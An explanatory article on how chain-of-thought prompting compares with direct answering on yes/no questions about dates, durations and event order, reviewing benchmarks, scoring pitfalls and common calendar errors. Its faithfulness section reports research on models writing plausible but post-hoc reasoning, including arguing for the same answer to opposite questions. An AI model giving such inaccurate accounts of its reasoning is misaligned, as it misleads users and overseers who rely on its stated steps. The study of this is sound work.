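# Chain-of-thought prompting and direct answering on yes/no questions about time

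## What is a yes/no question about time, and what are the ways of asking a model to answer it?

A yes/no question about time is a question about dates, order, duration or recurrence that can be answered correctly only with yes or no, or true or false. Examples are "Did the treaty come before the war?" and "Does this warranty still cover the repair?" People put such questions to large language models, which are programs that continue the text they are given. In the prompt, the instruction that accompanies the question, the user can request only the answer, request written reasoning before the answer, or split the task into pieces. Researchers have compared these methods since 2022, mostly on benchmarks, which are collections of questions with known answers.

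Take a contract signed on 15 March 2021 that runs for 30 months from that day. Was it in force on 1 October 2023? Thirty months is two and a half years, so the contract ended on 15 September 2023, and the answer is no. (A lawyer might put the last day at 14 September, which changes nothing here.)

Reaching the answer takes four steps. The model has to find the dates and the duration in the text, or recall them if the text omits them, then calculate the end date and compare 15 September with 1 October. Finally, it has to turn that comparison into a yes or a no. This last step is easy to overlook, but it matters because the same comparison gives "no" to "Was the contract in force?" and "yes" to "Had the contract ended?" Many questions need fewer steps. For example, deciding whether a war that ended in 1945 was over by 1950 takes no calculation.

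Models make mistakes at more than one of these points. Islakoglu and Kalo (2025) tested models on *ChronoSense*, a benchmark of true/false questions about events with stated years. The models sometimes confused start years with end years, miscalculated, or drew the wrong conclusion from a correct explanation.

### Where the dates come from

The contract question includes its dates, so a model can copy them from the prompt. The questions of Islakoglu and Kalo also include theirs. One gives the years of the fourth cholera pandemic (1863 to 1875) and the Second World War (1939 to 1945) and asks whether the pandemic came first. Another gives an event that first occurred in 1909 and recurs every 12 years, and asks whether it occurred again in 1921. Models can still draw on memory when the events are real. When Islakoglu and Kalo replaced the names with "Event A" and "Event B", four of the seven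 models they tested scored lower on comparisons of two events. The researchers suspect that the models had partly relied on memorised facts.

A story often gives no dates, so the order of events has to come from tense, from words such as "after", and from knowledge of what usually causes what, rather than from arithmetic. *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Tim, who drank a little too much and whose golf game was awful, from which a reader can infer that the drinking came first. Researchers often describe such cases with Allen's interval algebra, which has 13 possible relations between two stretches of time ("before", "meets", "overlaps", "during" and so on). Exactly one relation holds for any pair. The relations don't specify how long events last, and *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) traces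 the scheme to the need to represent events whose exact dates and durations are rarely given.

Other questions, such as whether one film came out later than another, require the model to recall dates. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) built 4,834 pairs of yes/no questions that compare recalled facts, including film release dates. The prompt doesn't give these dates, so a reader must look up any date in the model's reasoning to check it.

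### Three ways of asking

In direct answering, the user asks the model for only the answer: "A contract signed on 15 March 2021 runs for 30 months. Was it in force on 1 October 2023? Answer only yes or no." The model might respond "No."

Chain-of-thought prompting uses the same question but instructs the model to reason step by step before answering, all in one response. For example, the prompt might be "A contract signed on 15 March 2021 runs for 30 months. Was it in force on 1 October 2023? Think step by step, then answer yes or no." A plausible response is "The contract began on 15 March 2021. Two years later is 15 March 2023, and six more months lead to 15 September 2023. 1 October 2023 is after that date. No."

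Multi-step prompting divides the work over several prompts:

1. The opening prompt contains the contract sentence and the question, with the instruction "List the start date, the duration and the date in question. Do not answer yet." A plausible response is "15 March 2021; 30 months; 1 October 2023."
2. The next prompt is "What date is 30 months after 15 March 2021?", and the response is "15 September 2023."
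3. The last prompt is "A contract ended on 15 September 2023. Was it in force on 1 October 2023? Answer only yes or no." The response is "No."

A person or a program can check the intermediate result between prompts, or use a calendar function for the date arithmetic. But a mistake in the list of dates carries into every later prompt, which may no longer include the original wording needed to correct it.

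All of these prompts are zero-shot, meaning they contain no solved examples. A few-shot prompt puts a few solved examples before the question, and in few-shot chain-of-thought prompting the examples include the reasoning behind each answer.

Studies often enforce direct answering by capping the length of the response, at various limits. Islakoglu and Kalo allowed 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) for ordinary answers and 512 for chain of thought. Sixty-four tokens leave room for a short calculation, so a model given a "direct" score may have written out some reasoning before answering.

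### Where chain-of-thought prompting came from

Chain-of-thought prompting has a precursor in "scratchpads". *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) recounts that Nye and colleagues had models write intermediate computations on these, mainly for programs. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the name and the general method. Its prompts include a handful of worked examples, each with a question, a chain of reasoning and an answer. One example asks for the date ten days ago, given that a concert scheduled for 1 June 1943 was delayed by one day to today. In the worked reasoning, today is 2 June, so ten days ago was 23 May. Another example is a yes/no question about whether a pear would sink in water.

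At first, chain-of-thought prompting improved answers only in models of about 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than with direct answering. That threshold no longer applies. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) measured gains of more than 65 percentage points on mathematics in a model of 7 billion parameters.

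In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the worked examples and added "Let's think step by step" after the question. Accuracy rose from 49.3% to 67.5% on Date Understanding, which tests inferring dates but does not use yes/no questions. Their procedure used two prompts, one to elicit the reasoning and one to extract the answer from it. It still counts as chain-of-thought prompting because the second prompt adds no reasoning.

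Reasoning models are trained to work through a chain of thought without being instructed to. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained to do this by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts). OpenAI hid the chain from users and showed them a summary instead. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a comparable model, R1-Zero, without any human-written reasoning to imitate. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), simple rules rewarded correct answers and the right format. With such a model, the instruction "Answer only yes or no" controls what the user sees, but the model may still produce a long chain of thought before the visible answer.

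### Why it matters that the steps come first

Wei and colleagues ran two controls on math word problems to narrow down why chain-of-thought prompting helps. In one, the examples led the model to write dots instead of reasoning, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. In the other, the model gave its reasoning after the answer. Neither did noticeably better than direct answering, which suggests that extra length alone does not explain the benefit and that the reasoning has to come before the answer.

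This is because a model produces text one token at a time. It runs the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, outputs a token, adds it to the text, and runs the longer text through the same layers to get the next one. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down the working for a hard maths problem. Once the model has written "15 September 2023", it can use that date for every later token and only has to make the comparison. In direct answering, it has to add the 30 months, compare the dates and settle on "no" inside its layers before it outputs the first token of the answer, and an explanation it writes afterwards can't change what it has already written.

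*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves this formally. One run through the layers (a forward pass) can carry information through only as many steps as there are layers, whereas writing T tokens gives T passes in sequence. The paper defines the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can reach on it. It proves that a transformer, the usual design of language model, can do no better than this ceiling if filler replaces the content of its chain. In experiments on two mathematics benchmarks, erasing the chain lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that T written steps are enough to solve any problem that a Boolean circuit with T gates can solve. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of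 Thought* (2023) shows that chains add hardly any power if their length grows only with the logarithm of the input length, and considerably more if it grows in proportion to the input length.

None of this proves that a model needs written steps for the contract, because the theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. A large model may well be able to add 30 months to one date in a single pass. Kurtulush calculated that a related theoretical limit would apply only to prompts longer than is physically possible, but still found the expected pattern at ordinary lengths. Across three ordinary models, chain-of-thought prompting added 54 to 68 points on multi-step mathematics and between 0 and 4.6 points on two multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science. The accuracy of direct answers fell as problems needed more dependent steps, while accuracy with written steps stayed roughly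 level. The small gains on the knowledge tests are weaker evidence, since the models may have been trained on those questions. The pattern suggests that, for questions about time, written steps should help most where one date has to be calculated from another, and least where two given years only need comparing.

Newer designs let a model do more computation without writing more tokens. TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning* describes an OpenAI model with "recurrent depth", which works on a problem repeatedly before it produces an answer. If the number of repetitions is fixed, He and colleagues' argument still holds, because a constant number of passes only makes the circuit somewhat deeper. If the number grows with the problem, the model can do more of the sum before it writes the first token.

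### Scoring the answers

Flipping a fair coin gets half of any set of yes/no questions right on average. A model that always says "no" would get 80% on a set where "no" is correct four times out of five, but only 50% on a balanced set, where "yes" and "no" are correct equally often. Benchmark builders therefore balance their questions, and an accuracy of 50% on a balanced set is no better than guessing.

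Pairs of opposite questions show whether a model is guessing or favors one answer, which balancing the yes and no answers in a test does not. In each pair, the same answer cannot be correct for both questions, as with "Was A before B?" and "Was A after B?" for events that happened at different times. If A and B overlap, "no" may be correct for both, and the pair is useless. Paired accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model answers both questions correctly, and the inconsistency rate is the share in which it gives the same answer to both.

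| Behaviour | Accuracy on single questions | Paired accuracy | Inconsistency rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| "Yes" nine times in ten, whatever the question | 50% | 9% | 82% |
| Independent coin flips | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Always the wrong answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always the right answer | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The figures for coin flips follow from the four equally likely outcomes: yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no. One of the four is right on both questions, and two give the same answer twice. A model that says "yes" with probability p regardless of the question has a paired accuracy of p(1 − p), so any lean toward "yes" or "no" pushes it below 25%. In a study of before/after pairs, Qiu and colleagues found that LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from Meta, almost always gave the same answer to both questions, with 0.15% paired accuracy and 99.85% inconsistency. The bottom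 rows of the table show that a model can also be perfectly consistent and wrong every time.

Some responses contain no readable yes or no. Scorers usually count these unclear answers as wrong, so a model can score far below chance. Llama-3.1-8B scored 13% under direct answering on the two-event comparisons of Islakoglu and Kalo, who attribute such scores to the large number of unclear answers. Unclear answers can also badly distort comparisons between prompts. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions on general knowledge, Kojima and colleagues measured direct answering at 12.7% with one phrase for eliciting the final answer and at 54.3% with another. Chain-of-thought prompting scored 54.8% and 52.3% with the same two phrases. Changing only the phrase therefore turned a 42-point gain from chain-of-thought prompting into a 2-point loss.

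### What faithfulness means

A written chain of thought also looks like an account of how the model reached its answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasoning matches the process that produced the answer. Nobody can observe that process directly in a large model, so Arcuschin and colleagues measure what they call behavioural faithfulness, which is whether the reasoning and answers stay consistent across controlled pairs of prompts. They treat it as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness to the internal computation. For some pairs of opposite questions, a model gives plausible arguments for the same answer to both.

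Some researchers define "unfaithful" more narrowly. In *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought* (2024), a chain is unfaithful if wrong steps lead to a right answer or right steps to a wrong one. Suppose a response miscalculates the end of the contract as 15 August 2023 but correctly answers "no". The chain is unfaithful under this definition. Yet the model may have derived its "no" from that wrong date, in which case the chain reports the process accurately and is faithful in the broader sense.

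The reverse case is harder to spot. Every step can be correct, yet be a post-hoc rationalisation because the model was already likely to answer "no" for some other reason, such as a general bias towards that word. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) makes the point that reasoning written before an answer need not have caused it. Simple questions leave the most room for this. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports that on tasks a model can solve in a single step, its early internal states may already hold a coarse gist of the answer before it has written any reasoning.

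## How much do written steps help when the answer depends on date arithmetic?

The clearest yes/no figures come from *ChronoSense*. One of its tasks gives the year an event started and how long it lasted, and asks whether it ended in a particular year. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 55.2% of these questions right when answering directly, not far above guessing. It got 97.8% right when "Let's think step by step" was added to the prompt. The six other models in the test improved too. Written steps clearly help here, although part of the gap probably comes from the way the test scored direct answers.

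### Three tasks, three different gains

Islakoglu and Kalo wrote 16 true/false tasks with 500 test questions each, and "true" is the correct answer to half of them. Thirteen of the tasks compare two historical events. The other three are about a single invented "Event A", so remembered history is of no use, and they deal only in whole years:

- **End year.** An event started in 1948 and took exactly 39 years. Did it end in 1987?
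- **Next occurrence.** An event first occurred in 1773 and occurs every 5 years. Did it occur again in 1779?
- **Year within an interval.** Was the event happening in a given year?

The researchers tested seven models, all from 2024 or earlier. The table shows accuracy for three of them, with direct answering before the arrow and chain-of-thought prompting after it. An asterisk marks a run in which at least half of the 500 answers were unclear.

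| Task | GPT-4o | Phi-3-mini | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| End year | 55.2% → 97.8% | 60.4% → 99.6% | 55.8% → 79.8% |
| Next occurrence | 12.6%* → 100% | 43.2% → 96.2% | 8.2%* → 76.8% |
| Year within an interval | 100% → 99.8% | 99.4% → 98.4% | 45.2%* → 54.2% |

The interval task needs only comparisons, and GPT-4o and Phi-3-mini had no room to improve on it. Mistral-7B stayed close to chance even with written steps.

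The most striking result in the table, GPT-4o's rise from 12.6% to 100% on next occurrence, is also the least reliable. The starting score is far below chance because at least half of GPT-4o's direct answers contained no readable verdict. The model got 63 questions right, so its accuracy on the readable answers could be anywhere from 25% to 100%, depending on how many of the rest were unreadable. Some of the gain, possibly most of it, therefore comes from giving a usable answer more often.

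Unclear answers may also have lowered GPT-4o's direct scores on the end-year questions. When Islakoglu and Kalo put one solved example before these questions, GPT-4o scored 44.6%, and that run is marked as having 250 or more unclear answers. At most 250 answers were therefore readable, and 223 were correct, so GPT-4o got at least 89% of the readable ones right. It could evidently add a duration to a year without a long chain, at least when it gave a clear answer. The run without an example has no such mark, but GPT-4o missed only 224 questions in it, so the run would have gone unmarked even if every miss had been unclear.

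The cap on length (64 tokens for a direct answer, 512 for a chain of thought) is a likely cause of the gap. Islakoglu and Kalo acknowledge that cutting off long responses may have made the models miss some correct answers. A model that begins a direct answer with an explanation can run out of tokens before it reaches "true" or "false". Wording doesn't explain the gap, since GPT-4o's direct accuracy over three phrasings of the end-year question averaged 58%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, still far below 98%.

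The models also made real mistakes. Asked about the event that started in 1948 and took 39 years, Mistral-7B answered "false" and then explained that it would have ended in "1987 plus 39 years, which is 2026". It had found the right year and added the duration again. In the 1773 example, the same model answered "true" and described 1779 as five years after 1773. Mixtral-8x7B made a different sort of mistake while reasoning step by step about whether an event that first occurred in 1555 and recurs every 6 years occurred again in 1561. It checked whether 1561 is a multiple of 6, found that it isn't, and answered "false". It was right about the division but should have divided the six years since 1555, and extra room for working doesn't help when a model has chosen the wrong calculation.

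Results from *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) make it less likely that better formatting accounts for all of the *ChronoSense* gains, particularly in the weaker models. The paper introduces a benchmark of open-ended calendar calculations that scores an answer's format separately from its correctness. When the prompt spelled out the required format, validly formatted answers from Phi-4, a Microsoft model, rose from 74.6% to 97.8%, but correct answers fell from 40.8% to 35.8%. For Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, valid answers rose from 51.3% to 96.4% and correct ones from 17.8% to 26.8%. These calculations are harder than adding 39 to 1948, so the comparison with *ChronoSense* is loose.

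### Why a sum benefits from being written out

*To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) is a much broader comparison that avoids most of the trouble with unreadable answers. The researchers reviewed 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answering, in 1,218 separate comparisons. Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points in symbolic tasks (those that a program could solve by manipulating symbols, such as sorting words), 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. In all other categories together, average accuracy was 56.8% with chain-of-thought prompting and 56.1% without.

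Published results may overstate the benefits of a popular method, so the researchers also ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. They adapted the answer-extraction program to each model and dataset to limit the number of responses it couldn't read. The pattern held, with gains of up to 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, and little or no difference on questions of common sense and reading comprehension.

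Their most telling result is that on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, as much as 95% of the total gain from chain-of-thought prompting came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. The sign is only a rough marker of calculation, since a model can work out the end of the 30-month contract entirely in words ("two years later is 15 March 2023"). And because the sign may appear only in the response, users can't always use it to predict which questions will benefit.

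Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution to find out what written steps contribute. The plan sets out the quantities and how they relate, for instance as a short Python program, and execution works out the result. A model that wrote a plan and then had to answer at once usually missed most of the benefit of written steps. It did much better when it could work through the plan step by step, and in most settings a program that executed the plan did better still.

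The contract question needs only a short plan. The model is most likely to make a mistake when carrying it out, because it has to keep the year, month and day correct as it changes them.

Two of their findings complicate this account. Ten of the 14 models improved consistently with chain of thought on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions on general knowledge that seldom require calculation. Sprague and colleagues point out that StrategyQA was designed to reward breaking a question into parts. They also note that a chain of thought uses more computation than a direct answer. A fair comparison would give direct answering the same amount of computation, for example by combining the answers to several prompts, and the small differences outside mathematics and logic might then disappear.

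### The same date, counted in days

If written steps help mainly with carrying out the calculation, they should help more when the calculation gets longer and everything else stays the same. Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025) provide nearly that test in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, using open-ended questions. One version asks for the date 10 years and 21 days after 26 February 1068. A harder version states the same interval as 3,674 days. The answer to both is 19 March 1078, but the second requires the model to convert thousands of days into years and keep track of leap days.

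They ran Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a long "thinking" phase. For the 30-billion-parameter version, accuracy was as follows:

| How the question gives the duration | Without thinking | With thinking | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years, months and days | 97.0% | 98.2% | 1.2 |
| Days only | 20.9% | 89.6% | 68.7 |

In the column without thinking, the model still wrote about 330 words per question on the day counts, compared with about 3,700 in thinking mode. The table therefore compares a short chain with a very long one and doesn't test direct answering. The short chain was far from enough for the day counts, but for the version in years, months and days, nearly all of the long chain was unnecessary.

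The largest model in the family, with 235 billion parameters, improved only from 32.2% to 52.5% on the day counts, and reached just 45.4% when the durations were three times as long. Four smaller models, from 8 to 32 billion parameters, scored between 80% and 90% on both sets of questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute the largest model's results to a limit on what a model can represent internally, which further thinking can't raise. The smaller models' scores make that hard to accept as a general rule, because they show that models in this family can do date arithmetic.

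### How a yes or no can hide a wrong date

An error in the calculated date shows in the answer to an open-ended question, but often not in the answer to a yes/no question. Suppose a warranty runs out 1,000 days after 26 February 2023. The first year, to 26 February 2024, takes 365 days, and the second takes 366 because it contains 29 February 2024. That leaves 269 days, so the warranty runs out on 22 November 2025. A model that forgets the leap day has 270 days left and arrives at 23 November.

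If the question is whether the warranty runs out before 1 December 2025, both dates give the correct answer, "yes". If the cut-off is 23 November, the wrong date gives "no", although the right answer is "yes". This one-day error doesn't change the answer for any other cut-off. More generally, if a model's date is *e* days too late, its answer to "is it before the cut-off?" is wrong for exactly *e* cut-offs, the days after the true date up to and including the calculated one. If a test spread its cut-offs evenly over 100 days around the true date, a model that always forgot the leap day would score 99%.

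Questions that name an exact date usually expose an arithmetic error only when the correct answer is "yes". The model wrongly answers "no" to "Does it run out on 22 November 2025?", but its "no" to "Does it run out on 5 December 2025?" is correct despite the error. The end-year task in *ChronoSense* has this form. A model that miscalculated every end year would answer "false" almost every time and still get about half the questions right, so a score near 50% may come from bad arithmetic as easily as from guessing.

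Miao, Fu and Wei (2025), in *SPAN*, compared open and yes/no questions on harder date calculations. Each calculation starts from a date in one calendar, moves a few days, weeks or years, and converts the result to another calendar, such as from the Gregorian to the Hebrew. It appears once as an open question ("what is the date?") and once as a yes/no question ("is it this date?"). All six models were more accurate on the yes/no form, by 3.13 to 37.08 percentage points and by 18.86 on average. Miao and colleagues attribute this to the 50% chance of answering a yes/no question correctly without a precise calculation.

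That explanation doesn't quite fit their test, because the correct answer to every yes/no question was "yes". A model that always agreed would have scored 100%. The average over both question forms was only 34.5%, which puts the yes/no questions at roughly 44%, so the models failed to confirm the correct date more than half the time. Many of them had presumably calculated a different date and rejected the one in the question. The gap of nearly 19 points between the two forms suggests that in other cases they accepted a correct date they could not have calculated themselves. Only a test that also included wrong dates could show how often they would have accepted those.

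Written steps at least let the reader check the arithmetic. If the response to the warranty question contains "23 November 2025", anyone with a calendar can spot the mistake, even if the final "yes" is right.

### The usual mistakes

The same few errors recur across studies. Shbita, Gentile and colleagues at IBM list confusion between BC and AD, results consistently off by one, and inconsistent days of the week in *A Systematic Approach for Large Language Models Debugging* (2026). *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) grades the difficulty of date questions along similar lines, rating counting days within one month as easy, crossing the end of a month or a leap day as harder, and finding the day of the week for an arbitrary date as among the hardest.

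*Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that three small models, from Microsoft, Google and Meta, all answered Tuesday when asked what day 31 January is if 1 January is a Monday. The correct answer is Wednesday, because 31 January is 30 days later, which is four weeks and two days. If the question had been whether 31 January falls on a weekday, Tuesday would have led them to the right answer.

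Clock changes can also cause errors. When clocks go forward at 2:00 a.m., one minute after 1:59 is 3:00. The table lists such errors, each with a yes/no question whose answer would not reveal it.

| Calculation | Correct result | Slip | Question that hides the slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days from 25 February to 10 March 2024 | 14, because 2024 is a leap year | 13 | Is it more than a week? |
| Day of the week on 31 January, if 1 January is a Monday | Wednesday | Tuesday | Is it a weekday? |
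| Years from 1 March 44 BC to 1 March AD 14 | 57, because there was no year 0 | 58 | Is it more than 50 years? |
| One minute after 1:59 am, as clocks go forward | 3:00 am | 2:00 am | Is it before 4:00 am? |

Some of these are mistakes about the rules of the calendar. If a model doesn't apply the rule that 1 BC comes directly before AD 1, writing out the subtraction won't correct the error. Training can help. Shbita and colleagues used the errors they had found to generate new training examples, and the accuracy of IBM's Granite-3.3-8B on *Test of Time*, a benchmark of mostly open-ended temporal questions, rose from 25.4% to 48.9%.

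Newer models still have some of these problems. In *When 1+1 ≠ 2*, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, answered 23.1% of 1,000 synthetic questions incorrectly, even though all its answers were validly formatted.

### Does the trouble start with reading the date?

A model can also go wrong before it calculates anything. Many models split "2034" into four single-digit tokens and have to reassemble the year. In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) asked whether accuracy is limited by this splitting or by how a model represents time internally. They translated 750 English questions on date arithmetic, time zones and temporal relations into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa, then wrote each version in four date formats, for a total of 15,000 questions.

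The researchers measured splitting with a score that rises as a model's tokens depart from the natural units of a date. A Hausa date gets a high score when a model breaks up the month as well as the digits, with "Oktoba" becoming "O", "kt" and "oba". To study how a model represents years internally, they fitted a straight-line formula to recover each year from the numbers inside the model as it processed that year. A good fit means that the model lays years out roughly in order along a line, which ought to make adding and subtracting them easier.

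The link between date fragmentation and accuracy varied by language. In Hausa, models that fragmented dates more did much worse at date arithmetic (a correlation of −0.97), and Arabic looked similar (−0.89). In English, the correlation was weak (−0.17). The orderliness of the internal timeline was a better guide to English accuracy across the three kinds of question (a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.10 in Hausa). A regression on 285,000 individual answers found the same split between the two languages with less training text and the three with more.

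So split digits are probably not the main obstacle for someone who asks about contracts in English. But these are correlations across about twenty models, and Bhatia and colleagues didn't alter the tokens or the internal timeline to see whether accuracy changed. Some scores are also odd. GPT-4o averaged 71.3% in Arabic and only 54.3% in English on translations of the same questions, which is hard to explain by the amount of training text in each language alone.

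The study also used only direct answering, because the researchers thought chain-of-thought examples might let a model solve a question even when tokenization had split the date badly. That is plausible, since a model that begins by restating "10 Oktoba 2034" as day 10, month 10, year 2034 has already put the date back together. Whether this narrows the gap for Hausa remains untested.

### Is "arithmetic" the right dividing line?

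Many benchmarks divide questions about time into those that need arithmetic and those that need an understanding of meaning. In *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tested whether this division corresponds to two separate abilities and found little sign that it does. It may therefore be a poor basis for asking for written steps only on the arithmetic questions.

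Researchers reasoned that if temporal arithmetic were one ability, a model trained on one set of arithmetic questions should improve on another. They trained six models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on the arithmetic or semantic half of one of two benchmarks, *Test of Time* and *TRAM*. Accuracy rose by 6.8 to 23.1 points on the half a model had trained on, but changed by between −3.2 and +1.1 points on the matching half of the other benchmark. Training on arithmetic in *TRAM* raised scores on its semantic half by 11.1 points, but the researchers read the responses and found that the models had mostly learned to format their answers properly.

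Abbood and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate every question for 18 kinds of demand, including quantitative reasoning, logical reasoning and several sorts of knowledge. The ratings fitted poorly with the labels in *Test of Time*, where 679 questions in the semantic half made substantial quantitative demands, compared with only 41 in the arithmetic half. Training on questions about time improved the models most on questions that relied on everyday and social knowledge, even when the researchers had picked the training questions for their quantitative demands. When they trained the models on hard quantitative and logical problems unrelated to time, the models got better at that kind of reasoning, but their accuracy on questions about time barely changed (by an average of −0.06 points). The researchers conclude that the benchmarks largely test memory of how time usually works.

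Abbood and colleagues measured what carries over from training and never compared chains of thought with direct answers, so their result doesn't contradict the gains from written steps. Their benchmarks use free-form and multiple-choice questions, and the transfer result comes from only two of those benchmarks. Training a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, on one set of arithmetic questions did raise its score on the other by 3.7 points, so the separation may be less strict in larger models.

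Their result is evidence against using the label "arithmetic" to decide when to ask for steps, and so are the results of the other studies. *ChronoSense* classes the interval task as arithmetic, yet GPT-4o gained nothing from reasoning on it. Zhang and colleagues' two versions of the 1068 question are both date arithmetic and have the same answer, but long reasoning added about 1 point on one and 69 on the other. A better guide is whether the model has to produce a date or number that the prompt doesn't contain, and how many operations that takes. By this measure, written steps are needed for "Was the contract in force on 1 October 2023?" when the prompt gives a duration of 30 months, but hardly needed when it gives the end date.

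## Can reasoning make the answer worse when the dates are already given?

Chain-of-thought prompting seemed to make answers worse in one test where the prompt gave every year needed. Islakoglu and Kalo asked GPT-4o about pairs of events with stated years, and its accuracy fell from 87% with direct answering to 65% with chain-of-thought prompting. Written steps should make little difference on such questions, because the model only has to compare the years. Unfinished or unreadable responses could account for much, perhaps all, of the drop.

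### Thirteen ways for two events to be related

The questions cover all thirteen relations of Allen's interval algebra. *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines each relation by comparing the start and end points of two events. The table gives an example of event A for each relation, with event B running from 1950 to 1960. Six relations have a reverse, which describes how B relates to A, and "equals" is its own reverse.

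| Relation of A to B | Example of A | What must be true | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| before | 1940–1945 | A ends before B starts | after |
| meets | 1940–1950 | A ends when B starts | met-by |
| overlaps | 1945–1955 | A starts first, B starts before A ends, A ends first | overlapped-by |
| starts | 1950–1955 | Both start together, A ends first | started-by |
| during | 1953–1957 | A starts later and ends earlier | contains |
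| finishes | 1955–1960 | A starts later, both end together | finished-by |
| equals | 1950–1960 | Both start together and end together | equals |

The scheme also covers everyday questions. *Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs* (2025) treats a missed deadline as "before" because the deadline comes before the present.

Checking any of the relations takes at most three comparisons and no arithmetic. Islakoglu and Kalo work in whole years, so "meets" means only that one event ended in the year the other began. Two events that both ran from 2016 to 2017 might have started months apart, with one contained in the other, so the researchers never ask whether one event contains another when both have the same start and end years.

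### What the seven models scored

The table shows average accuracy over the thirteen relations, with 500 questions for each. The solved examples contain no reasoning. An asterisk means that for most relations, at least half the answers were unclear.

| Model | Direct | Direct, one example | Direct, three examples | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 93% | 95% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 75% | 78% | 69% |
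| Phi-3-mini | 56% | 59% | 66% | 75% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 54% | 56% | 58% | 57% |
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 47% | 49% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13%* | 1%* | 1%* | 75% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9%* | 75% | 26%* | 75% |

Gemma and Llama appear to gain more than 60 points from reasoning, but most of their direct answers contained no "true" or "false" to score. Gemma scored 75% with chain of thought, and also 75% without it when given a single solved example. The instruction to think step by step may therefore have done little more than get Gemma to give an answer that could be scored. Solved examples made Llama's answers even harder to score, so only its chain-of-thought run gives much evidence of how well it can compare years.

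The Phi-3-mini results support reasoning more strongly. Answering directly, the model scored between 47% and 50% on seven of the relations, about what it would score by giving nearly the same answer to every question. With written steps, it scored 87% on "meets" and 85% on "finishes", but its score on "overlaps" fell from 65% to 54%.

### How much of GPT-4o's fall is real?

GPT-4o did worse with chain-of-thought prompting on all thirteen relations. It lost an average of 14 points on the four relations that need one comparison, 24 on the seven that need two, and 34 on "overlaps" and "overlapped-by", which need three. Each extra comparison is another chance to make a mistake. It also makes the response longer, and so more likely to reach the 512-token limit (very roughly 380 words) before the model gives its answer.

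GPT-4o scored 99% on the benchmark's arithmetic questions under the same 512-token limit, so that limit was often sufficient. But an interval question takes longer to work through because it has two named events and four years.

GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on "finished-by" fell from 79% to 45% with chain-of-thought prompting, but the lower score is misleading because that run is marked as having 250 or more unclear answers. The calculation used earlier for GPT-4o's end-year questions gives an accuracy of at least 89% on the run's readable responses.

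None of GPT-4o's chain-of-thought runs has that mark, but this doesn't rule out unreadable responses. Its lowest score was 50.4% on "overlaps", or 248 misses, too few to receive the mark even if all of them were unreadable. Across all thirteen relations, if about a quarter of the step-by-step responses had no readable verdict, the rest were as accurate as the direct answers. Islakoglu and Kalo don't report how many responses were unreadable. Even a count would leave some doubt, because the longest responses may belong to the hardest questions, and excluding them would make accuracy look higher.

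In the experiment, adding "Let's think step by step" under a 512-token limit lowered GPT-4o's score, and direct answering with three examples worked much better. This matters to anyone who runs a model under a similar limit, since a missing verdict is useless whatever the reason. The experiment doesn't show that reasoning made GPT-4o worse at comparing years. It also didn't test solved examples that include reasoning, which might have combined the benefits of examples and reasoning.

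### What newer tests add

Nobody appears to have rerun these questions with newer models or a longer limit. The closest work is Zhou and colleagues' benchmark of 1,200 yes/no questions about Allen's relations, which allows 8,192 tokens, sixteen times the original limit. Its questions give relations between events instead of years. For example, given that A is after C and B is during C, the model must decide whether A is after B. The hardest questions involve 16 events and about 60 stated relations.

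DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, still ran out of room on 74 of the 200 hardest questions before it produced an answer. It got 125 of the other 126 right, and in 121 of those 125 every step it listed was valid. Its score of 62.5% on the 200 questions was therefore low mainly because of the length limit, not faulty logic. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always finished within the limit, and they answered 92% and 97% of the questions correctly over all six levels of difficulty. Zhou and colleagues didn't test direct answering, so their results can't show whether reasoning helped.

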